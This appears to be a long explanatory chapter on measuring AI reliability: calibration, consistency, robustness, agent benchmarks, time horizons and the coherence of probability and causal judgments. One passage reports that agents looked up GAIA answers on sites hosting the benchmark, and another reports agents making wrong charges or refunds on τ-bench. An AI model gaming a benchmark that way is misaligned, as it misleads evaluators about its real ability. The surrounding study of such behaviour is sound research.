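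Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a task. The usual measure divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, so a system that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. This ratio can hide changes in individual results. A system that solves 80 of 100 tasks both before and after rewording scores 1, even if it now fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail. An evaluator can detect this by comparing results task by task, then checking how many results also change when the tasks are rerun without rewording.

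### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Mistakes do less harm if a system's confidence shows which answers to check. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To measure calibration error, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

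Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if the separation is perfect and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

The Brier score, used earlier for the rain forecasts, combines the two. Here it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This version omits the second term for the opposite outcome, which halves the scores. Each invented system below gets 70 of 100 answers right.

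| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every answer | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 90% on every right answer, 60% on every wrong one | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The system that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The system in the third row is equally well calibrated and much more helpful, because a user who accepts only its 90% answers cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. The last system is badly calibrated, yet a user who checks every answer given with less than 75% confidence will catch every mistake. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer with enough past results can relabel "60%" as "almost certainly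 wrong", but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the system gives them all the same number.

Agreement between repeated runs can also serve as a measure of confidence. It can reveal random errors but not systematic ones, because runs that all make the same mistake still agree.

### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, applied these measures to agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The second is the airline part of τ-bench. They kept only its 26 tasks without known errors, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

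Each agent did every task five times. Where a model had a temperature setting, it was set to zero so that the model always picked the most probable token. Some variation still remains, because a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. The agents then repeated the tasks with instructions that GPT-4o had rewritten to look like hasty typing, with simulated tool failures, and with changes such as a new date format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

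They grouped the results into four dimensions:

- Consistency covers the outcome, the sequence of actions, and the time and money used.
- Robustness covers reworded instructions, tool failures and changed formats.
- Predictability is one minus the Brier score.
- Safety depends on how often the agent broke a rule and how serious that was, as judged by GPT-4o.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

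Their main conclusion is that accuracy improved greatly over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. On the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) averages 16.7% accuracy and 0.69 reliability over both benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 (April 2026) averages 71.1% and 0.84.

The two scales aren't really comparable, though. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.69 for reliability while failing five tasks out of six, partly because steady failure counts as consistency and partly because robustness compares one low accuracy with another. GPT-5.5 is about half as far from a perfect score as Claude 3 Haiku in reliability, and about a third as far in accuracy. By this measure, reliability still improved more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is smaller.

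The consistency score also doesn't show directly how often a success fails to repeat. The top two rows of the next table come from Princeton's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, and the other two are calculated from them. GPT-5.5's consistency score is 0.40 short of perfect, or 0.50 after correcting for five runs. A quarter of that, 12.5%, is the chance that one run of a random task succeeds and a second run fails. Since 62.8% of runs succeed, a second run fails after a success about 20% of the time.

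| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a success repeats | 61% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that a failure repeats | 94% | 80% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same consistency score, but a user would notice a big difference between them. GPT-5.5 repeats its successes much more dependably and its failures less dependably, and these changes almost cancel out in the score. Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Judging by Claude 3 Haiku's figures, it may also be partly because weak models fail the same tasks every time.

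Older reports of this work give different numbers. *New Paper*, which announced the first version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The formula used then scored every task zero unless its five runs all agreed. With the corrected formula, the averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also found that agents had often looked up GAIA answers on websites that host the benchmark, so it blocked the common sites.

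The agents' methods also varied from run to run. They tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Resource use varied too, and GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average.

### Better calibration without better judgment

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. But an agent's calibration can improve without any change in its confidence if it gets more tasks right.

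This may have happened on τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues found every agent overconfident. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* results show an accuracy of 20.5% and a calibration error of 0.67, and its *GPT-5.2* results show 60.3% and 0.27. Both imply an average confidence of about 88%. For GPT-5.5, whose accuracy is 79.5% in Princeton's *Agent* summary, the same calculation gives about 90%. All three models seem to have reported similar confidence, though the newer ones were right more often. On GAIA, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.2's average confidence was only about 52% by this calculation.

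Discrimination improved on τ-bench, from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and roughly 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA it stagnated, and it got worse for some recent models. The agent with the highest GAIA accuracy, 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination of the fifteen agents, at 0.57. Users can expect about one in five of its answers to be wrong, and its confidence scores are almost no help in identifying which ones.

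Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness when tools failed, but the test was mild. The program injected a fault into 20% of tool calls and then, according to the published pseudocode, retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore have seen only about 2% of calls fail (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Scores varied more between models when instructions were reworded, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA, but a rewording can change the task. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and a published rewording of it mentions Paris, which gives away part of the answer.

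Safety improved a lot in newer models. On τ-bench, GPT-4o flagged rule violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's tasks and 5% of GPT-5.2's. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, that they used only one harness for each, and that a language model judged safety. They also say that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy. τ-bench is also small. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar tasks, however many times the agent repeats each one.

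They also argue that reliability needs its own measures because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would automatically be reliable, but say separate measures are needed until then. They accept that more consistency isn't always better, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would be a poor one.

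### Longer tasks and scattered errors

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the real gap may be larger.

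Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is inevitable. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and succeeded half the time at 16 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time at about 5 hours. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for the model. The horizon can't show whether Claude Mythos Preview resembles system A or system B, because a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks fits both. METR estimates horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates, and extending that curve to 99% gives a horizon of under four minutes. That estimate goes far beyond what the data can support, but it shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can be left to do two days of work unchecked.

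Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors become more systematic or more scattered as tasks get longer. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, mostly at least 30 times per question, split the error into squared bias and variance, and calculated the share that comes from variance. They call this share "error-incoherence", but "noise share" is a clearer name because the measure has nothing to do with whether a model's beliefs fit together.

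For tasks that a system either solves or doesn't, the noise share is the chance that a second run succeeds after the first fails. It is 0 for system A and 50% for system B. Based on the GAIA table, it is about 6% for Claude 3 Haiku, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Among these three models, the failures of the more accurate ones are less predictable.

Hägele and colleagues found that the noise share rose as the reasoning got longer on science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

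Models write more on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had a much higher noise share, although their accuracy was about the same. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter, since a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. In support of that doubt, accuracy rose when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, and the noise share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

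As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the noise share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The noise share can rise even when answers become less scattered, if squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance. For example, if squared bias falls from 80 to 10 while variance falls from 20 to 10, the noise share rises from 20% to 50%.

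Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments give only limited support for this. When a model shows bias on an exam question, it usually just doesn't know the answer, which isn't much like having a wrong goal. The researchers also chose tasks where they think the models' training had aimed at the right result, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards the wrong one.

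Averaging several answers to the same question is a simple way to reduce scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, but the bias did not change. Averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending a refund or deleting a file.

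### How people compare

Researchers measure the same kind of noise in people by showing an expert the same case twice, far enough apart for the expert to forget it. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected such studies in their 2021 book *Noise*. In one, 22 physicians examined the same 13 angiograms, which are X-ray images of blood vessels, several months apart. They disagreed with their own earlier assessments between 63% and 92% of the time. In another, software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their estimates differed by 71% on average.

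Other experts are more consistent. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) asked 72 fingerprint examiners to re-examine pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. GPT-5.5 repeated about 80% of its successes on GAIA, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the examiners were judging unclear evidence, while GAIA questions have one right answer.

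People and models can be compared more fairly on GAIA itself, where Rabanser and colleagues say people typically get over 90% right. Anyone who averages 90% must have a consistency of at least 0.64, since (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and uneven results across tasks can only raise it. That minimum is above GPT-5.5's 0.60, although several other models scored over 0.8.

Averaging repeated answers helps people less than it helps o4-mini. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one, but an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else. A second guess made three weeks later helped about a third as much as one from someone else. People remember their first answer and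 tend to stay close to it, whereas a fresh run of a model has no memory of the earlier answer.

People are also overconfident. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in the 1970s, people got a substantial share of general-knowledge questions wrong even when they said they were certain of the answers. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the calculation for τ-bench, agents' confidence changed much less than their accuracy, which suggests a similar pattern.

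Measured overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that experimenters had favoured trick questions. When Gigerenzer's team drew German cities at random and asked people which of two was larger, the overconfidence practically disappeared. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, probably because they find out the next day whether they were right. An evaluator who reports that a model is overconfident should therefore state how difficult the questions were and how they were chosen.

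*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on tasks that included predicting American football results, answering trivia questions and identifying sketches from a drawing game. People and models were often overconfident, to a similar degree. They differed most in how they revised their estimates after doing the task. People who had overestimated their score usually lowered their estimate afterwards, at least a little. But Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

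That result comes from one task and one model, which is now old. In the newer CogBattery results, the largest models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people's did. But those were short laboratory tasks, whereas the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study rated their confidence after many steps of their own work, so they had more to misjudge.

Users often don't see a model's confidence and have to guess it from the wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations were no more accurate but made people more confident. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", people became better at telling right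 answers from wrong ones.

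## Testing probability and causal judgments

Some questions have no right answer to check a model's confidence against. Linda, the outspoken woman in Tversky and Kahneman's problem, is fictional, so there is no fact about whether she is a bank teller. But an evaluator can still ask a model several related questions about her and check whether its answers are consistent with one another under probability theory.

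### Three rules and how to score them

For any events A and B, probabilities must obey three rules:

- The probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1 (the complement rule).
- "A and B" is never more probable than A, or than B (the conjunction rule).
- "A or B" is never less probable than A, or than B (the disjunction rule).

In the Linda problem, A is "Linda is a bank teller" and B is "Linda is a feminist". People who consider "A and B" more probable than A break the conjunction rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The three invented judges below all give a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 70% chance that she is a feminist.

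| Judge | Both | At least one | Conjunction error | Disjunction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7% | 73% | None | None |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | Single | Single |
| Carla | 80% | 5% | Double | Double |

A single error breaks the rule for one of the two events, and a double error breaks it for both. Ben's 30% for "both" is higher than the 10% for "bank teller" but lower than the 70% for "feminist", so he makes a single error of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Carla's 80% is higher than either figure, so she makes a double error. The size of a double error is measured from the higher of the two figures, so hers is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

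The two kinds of error can have different causes. Someone who estimates "both" by averaging 10% and 70% will say 40%, which is a single error. Averaging can't produce a double error, so Carla must have used another method or been careless.

Error rates are easier to interpret when compared with two extreme cases. Someone who answers at random will rate "both" as more likely than at least one of the events two-thirds of the time, and as more likely than each of them one-third of the time. Someone who answers 50% to everything never breaks any of the three rules. A low error rate is therefore good evidence of coherent judgment only if the answers also vary sensibly.

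As with the bat-and-ball problem, the questions should be new, because a model may have learned the answers to published ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI model built for making decisions, on a published conjunction problem and an edited version with the same logic. Jev got the published version right in all 500 runs and the edited version wrong in all 500. It had probably learned the published answer, although a single edited problem can't rule out that something about the edit misled it.

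Models that avoid the conjunction fallacy can still break less famous rules of probability. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke the conjunction rule on at most 10% of items. But in another check, their probabilities moved the wrong way on 27–47% of items as evidence for or against something accumulated.

### GPT-5 forecasts an election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with people on all three rules. The human data came from Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, who had questioned 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person made 78 judgments, on a scale from 0 to 100, about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states. Some were asked about Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and others about Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The first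 six questions each concerned one candidate in one state. The other 72 combined two states, such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri", or asked about one result given another.

Imannezhad and colleagues simulated 553 of these participants in November 2025, using a version of GPT-5 from that August. Each run began with a one-sentence persona that gave a real participant's age, gender, education and home state. The model then received the same instructions as the participants, which asked for intuitive first impressions and for answers that ignored the election's outcome. It answered the same 78 questions, for a total of 43,134 judgments.

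| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction judgments with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average complement gap, one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average complement gap, two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The complement gap for one state is how far the probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win are from adding up to 1. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should also add up to 1.

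GPT-5 was far more coherent than people on every measure. About 22% of people's conjunction judgments contained a double error, compared with about 0.1% of GPT-5's. People's results were close to those of someone answering at random. On the two-state check, they did worse than someone who always answers 50%, whose four answers would add up to 2, for a gap of 1. Some participants may have stopped thinking about their answers, because moving a slider 78 times is tedious.

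On average, GPT-5 put Trump's chances 84 points above Biden's in Montana and 39 points below them in Michigan, so its low error rate didn't come from answering 50% to everything. The low rate also didn't depend on knowledge of who had won. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked 100 of the simulated participants about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, conjunction errors fell further, to 12.9%.

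The 18.8% figure may also exaggerate how incoherent GPT-5 was, because it includes errors of any size. GPT-5 gave Biden about a 9% chance of winning Missouri and a 32% chance of winning Ohio. If Biden won Missouri, he would almost certainly win Ohio too, so a sensible forecast for winning both is just below 9%. An answer of 10% would count as a conjunction error. Imannezhad and colleagues report that GPT-5's error sizes clustered near zero.

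### Personas, memory and 553 copies of one model

The personas were meant to make the model's answers comparable with those of individual people, but Imannezhad and colleagues found no clear effect of age, gender or education on GPT-5's error rates, apart from a modest interaction between gender and education. Binz and colleagues likewise found that such details hardly improve predictions about individuals. The 553 runs are therefore more like repeated tests of one participant than tests of 553 different people.

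This undermines the study's significance tests, which paired each run with a person as if the runs were separate individuals. The difference in error rates is too large to be due to chance in this model's sampling. But the tiny p-values are not evidence about other models, or about GPT-5 with other instructions.

The memory window matters more. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 only its seven most recent questions and answers, to imitate the limits of human working memory. But the six one-state questions came first, so they all fitted in the window. If GPT-5 had just given Biden 32% in Ohio, that number was still available when it answered for Trump, and it could simply subtract to get 68%. Its near-perfect score on the one-state complement rule may therefore result from having access to its earlier answers.

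To obey the conjunction rule, GPT-5 had to keep its combined forecasts consistent with its one-state forecasts, but those had all left the window by the eighth combined question. It had to answer the remaining 65 questions without seeing the one-state forecasts, which may be why it broke the conjunction rule much more often than the complement rule.

Imannezhad and colleagues didn't try other window lengths and expected the window to have only a minor influence, but an experiment on another model suggests it matters more. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's next daily return falling in a certain range. When they asked about each event in a separate session, the answers often contradicted each other, but the contradictions almost disappeared when they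 asked about all 14 in one query. A fairer test of GPT-5 would compare its performance with no memory, memory of seven answers and full memory.

People could also look back at recent answers, since their one-state questions came in a single block, but they still broke the complement rule. So the comparison does show that GPT-5 made better use of similar information. However, GPT-5 could reason before it answered, because the researchers left its reasoning at the default setting, medium, even though the instructions asked for first impressions.

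GPT-5 runs with more conjunction errors also had more disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, whereas among people the correlation was 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error in GPT-5, and note that it resembles an early "quantum" theory of human judgment. In that theory, which borrows its mathematics from physics, thinking about one event changes the state of mind in which a person judges the next. The theory links the two kinds of error and allows single errors but not double ones.

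There is a simpler explanation. Probability theory also requires that

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Ben's answers about Linda satisfy this equation, since 0.10 + 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.50. His "both" is 0.20 too high for the conjunction rule, so his "at least one" must be 0.20 too low for the disjunction rule. A model whose answers satisfy the equation will make the two errors together, whatever caused the first. The two sets of states also had very different error rates, and pooling them would raise the correlation further. Imannezhad and colleagues warn that the correlation could be a side effect of how few errors GPT-5 made.

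### Answers pulled towards the middle

Earlier models made errors that looked much more human. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. For example, they asked how likely a random day in England in 2025 was to be rainy, cold, both, or at least one of the two. Then they combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these:

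P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

People's answers come close to zero on the first sum, which adds two terms and subtracts two, but are usually above zero on the second, which adds two and subtracts one. The deviation is about twice as large on sums with two more added terms than subtracted ones. All four models showed this pattern, although the larger versions deviated less.

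One explanation is that people start from coherent probabilities but pull every answer towards 50%. Suppose someone imagines eight days, counts the rainy ones, and then adds one rainy day and one dry day to allow for the small sample. On average, their answer will be 0.8 times the underlying probability, plus 0.1. Underlying values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 satisfy the second sum (0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0), but the answers become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, which leaves 0.10 over. The extra 0.1 in each answer cancels out only if the sum adds as many terms as it subtracts.

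This account is called the Bayesian sampler. A rival theory, in which people sometimes misremember or miscount their examples, predicts nearly the same thing, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that the models' answers don't distinguish between the two. They favour the Bayesian sampler because training a model to predict text can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but that description relies on an assumption they admit may not strictly hold for tokens. A habit of giving cautious answers would also produce the pattern. So although the models' errors matched people's in direction and relative size, this doesn't show that the same process produced both.

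GPT-5's answers about the election do not fit this pattern. If it had pulled them towards the middle in the same way, its probabilities for the four combinations of results in two states would have added up to 1.2, a gap of 0.2. The average gap was only 0.001. The one-state complement check could not have detected this shrinking, because the two extra 0.1s exactly replace what the shrinking takes away. Shrinking cannot explain the human gap of 1.25, because even someone who always answered 50% would have a gap of only 1.

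### Checking forecasts before the event

People increasingly use models to forecast events such as elections and wars, and they want to know how good the forecasts are before the events happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) assembled ten rules for this purpose in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Some are the rules above. Others require, for example, that two wordings of one question get the same probability, or that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both A and B. The researchers score a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, as in a Dutch book. A forecaster fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

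OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the complement check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites. This check requires the probabilities of an event happening and not happening to add up to 100%. The model also failed the rewording check, which requires the same probability for a reworded question, on 56%. A forecaster that always says 50% passes both checks without any knowledge, but it fails the conditional probability check. That check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

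This may help explain why the conditional rule predicted accuracy better than the complement rule did. Across the forecasters tested, violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions, while violations of the complement rule correlated at 0.60 and −0.36. With all ten rules combined, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. But the same forecasters' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.38 and 0.55, so the link between rule violations and accuracy must be partly due to better models doing better on everything.

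Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit one rule, neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead trained a small model for accuracy, using the outcomes of past events. The model's consistency violations fell by 15% overall, but its violations of the complement rule rose by 46%.

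Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. It still contradicted itself when it answered related questions separately. Its average squared error on the complement rule was 0.047, which would mean a typical gap of about 22 points between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. GPT-5's gap in the election study was practically zero, which is another reason to suspect that the memory window helped it.

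Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair the forecasts:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in complement and partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | −86% |

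Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts. The second repair produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. The fourth left some contradictions but improved accuracy the most, though by only 2.7% when it had no access to the forecaster's reasoning. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but finding out which requires evidence about the event.

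Newer models vary widely in how coherent their probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, by the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked by betting at the model's probabilities. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges for a stock's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges together. Someone who buys bets on the two parts and sells a bet on the whole is certain to gain 3.34 points across three bets, or 0.011 per unit. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while their Brier scores differed by only about a tenth. Still, more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

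GPT-OSS-120B also contradicted itself more after irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Contradictions increased most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or reported a gut feeling of "around 70%". A forecaster could conceivably learn something about the stock from either of these last two remarks, but the new probabilities should still agree with each other. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the contradictions, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions of the standard test.

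Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder kind of consistency, in which the model must first work out something the text doesn't say. In one problem, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. The model isn't told whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless, but it can judge this from the paper's record. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that the Gazette is careful, 11.4% that the plant closes if it is, and 37.4% if it isn't. The overall chance that the plant closes must then be

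0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Five other models had larger gaps, mostly on problems that described the evidence in words such as "usually" or involved claims with several parts. Nearly all the models passed the simpler checks, including the complement rule.

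A gap can come from unstable answers, a stable contradiction or both, so Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, and their gaps varied about equally with the wording. Averaging over wordings would mostly cancel out GLM's gaps, which varied around values close to zero, but would still leave a contradiction in Gemini's answers because its gaps varied around values further from zero.

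The remaining errors differed between models and did not look like a shared human-like bias. On claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were too high compared with its own breakdown, as in the conjunction fallacy, but Gemini's were too low. Models that reasoned longer weren't more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400–500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came third, used about 17,000. The study measured each model's average gap from only 90 such comparisons, so small differences between models mean little.

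### Two causes of one effect

Judgments about causes must also be consistent with each other. For example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain why a lawn is wet in the morning. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, an inference called explaining away.

How much less likely depends on three things: how often each cause occurs, how strong it is, and whether anything else can wet the lawn. Suppose it rains on half of all nights, the sprinkler runs on half of them, and the two are independent. Each wets the lawn 80% of the time when it is present, so each has a strength of 0.8. The lawn stays dry only if every cause that is present fails. With both, that happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the lawn is wet 96% of the time. This way of combining causes is called a noisy-OR, and its general formula is

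P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the strengths, and the factor for any absent cause drops out. The background rate, b, is the chance that something unmentioned, such as dew, produces the effect. The table shows the expected number of wet lawns in 100 nights, 25 of each kind.

| Nights | Wet, if nothing else wets the lawn | Wet, if the background rate is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
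| Rain and sprinkler | 24 | 24.2 |
| Rain only | 20 | 21 |
| Sprinkler only | 20 | 21 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 |

If there is no dew, a wet lawn and an idle sprinkler mean that it must have rained, since all 20 such mornings followed rain. With the sprinkler on, it rained on 24 of 44 wet mornings, so the probability of rain falls from 1.00 to 0.55. If there is dew, the probability is 0.81 (21 of 26) with the sprinkler off and 0.54 (24.2 of 45.2) with it on. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.45 to 0.27, although both sets of answers are rational.

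An evaluator also has to say which two cases they are comparing. The figures above compare a sprinkler that was off with one that was on. Someone who doesn't know whether the sprinkler was on and then learns that it was should lower the probability of rain by less, from 0.69 to 0.55 without dew and from 0.63 to 0.54 with it.

In experiments, people typically explain away too little. Part of this apparent bias may come from the experimenter's assumption that the causes in the story are the only ones. A participant who silently allows for dew as another cause of wet grass will seem to lower the probability of rain too little after learning that the sprinkler was on.

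### Twenty models and 48 students

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 New York University students, whose answers came from a 2017 experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. The students read short stories about the economy, the weather or society, in which either of two causes could produce the same effect. They then answered 11 kinds of question on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, they judged how likely one cause was, given the effect and the other cause. The models received the same information in a text prompt.

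The stories gave no causal strengths or base rates, so the questions had no single right answer. Dettki and colleagues looked for the noisy-OR model, with its own strengths and background rate, that best fitted the answers of each participant group or language model. To check that the fit wasn't an accident, they fitted ten of the questions and predicted the eleventh, repeating this for each question. Most of the language models' answers fitted well, and several were about as predictable as the students' or more so. A good fit shows that a language model answers as if it had one stable set of assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right or that the network contains anything like a noisy-OR.

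Dettki and colleagues subtracted the fitted background rate from the fitted average strength of the stated causes to score how strictly a person or model sticks to those causes. In the lawn example, the score is 0.8 without dew and 0.6 with it. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1, which means that the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else ever does.

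Most of the models also lacked two biases that people show on such problems. The first is weak explaining away. The presence of the other cause lowered the students' probability estimates by only about 0.1, but lowered most models' estimates by much more. The second bias, which psychologists call a Markov violation, appears when the effect is unknown. If rain and the sprinkler are independent, learning that the sprinkler was on should not change the estimated probability of rain, but people tend to think that one cause makes the other more or less likely. Most models gave nearly the same answer with and without the other cause, though a minority made the same error as people.

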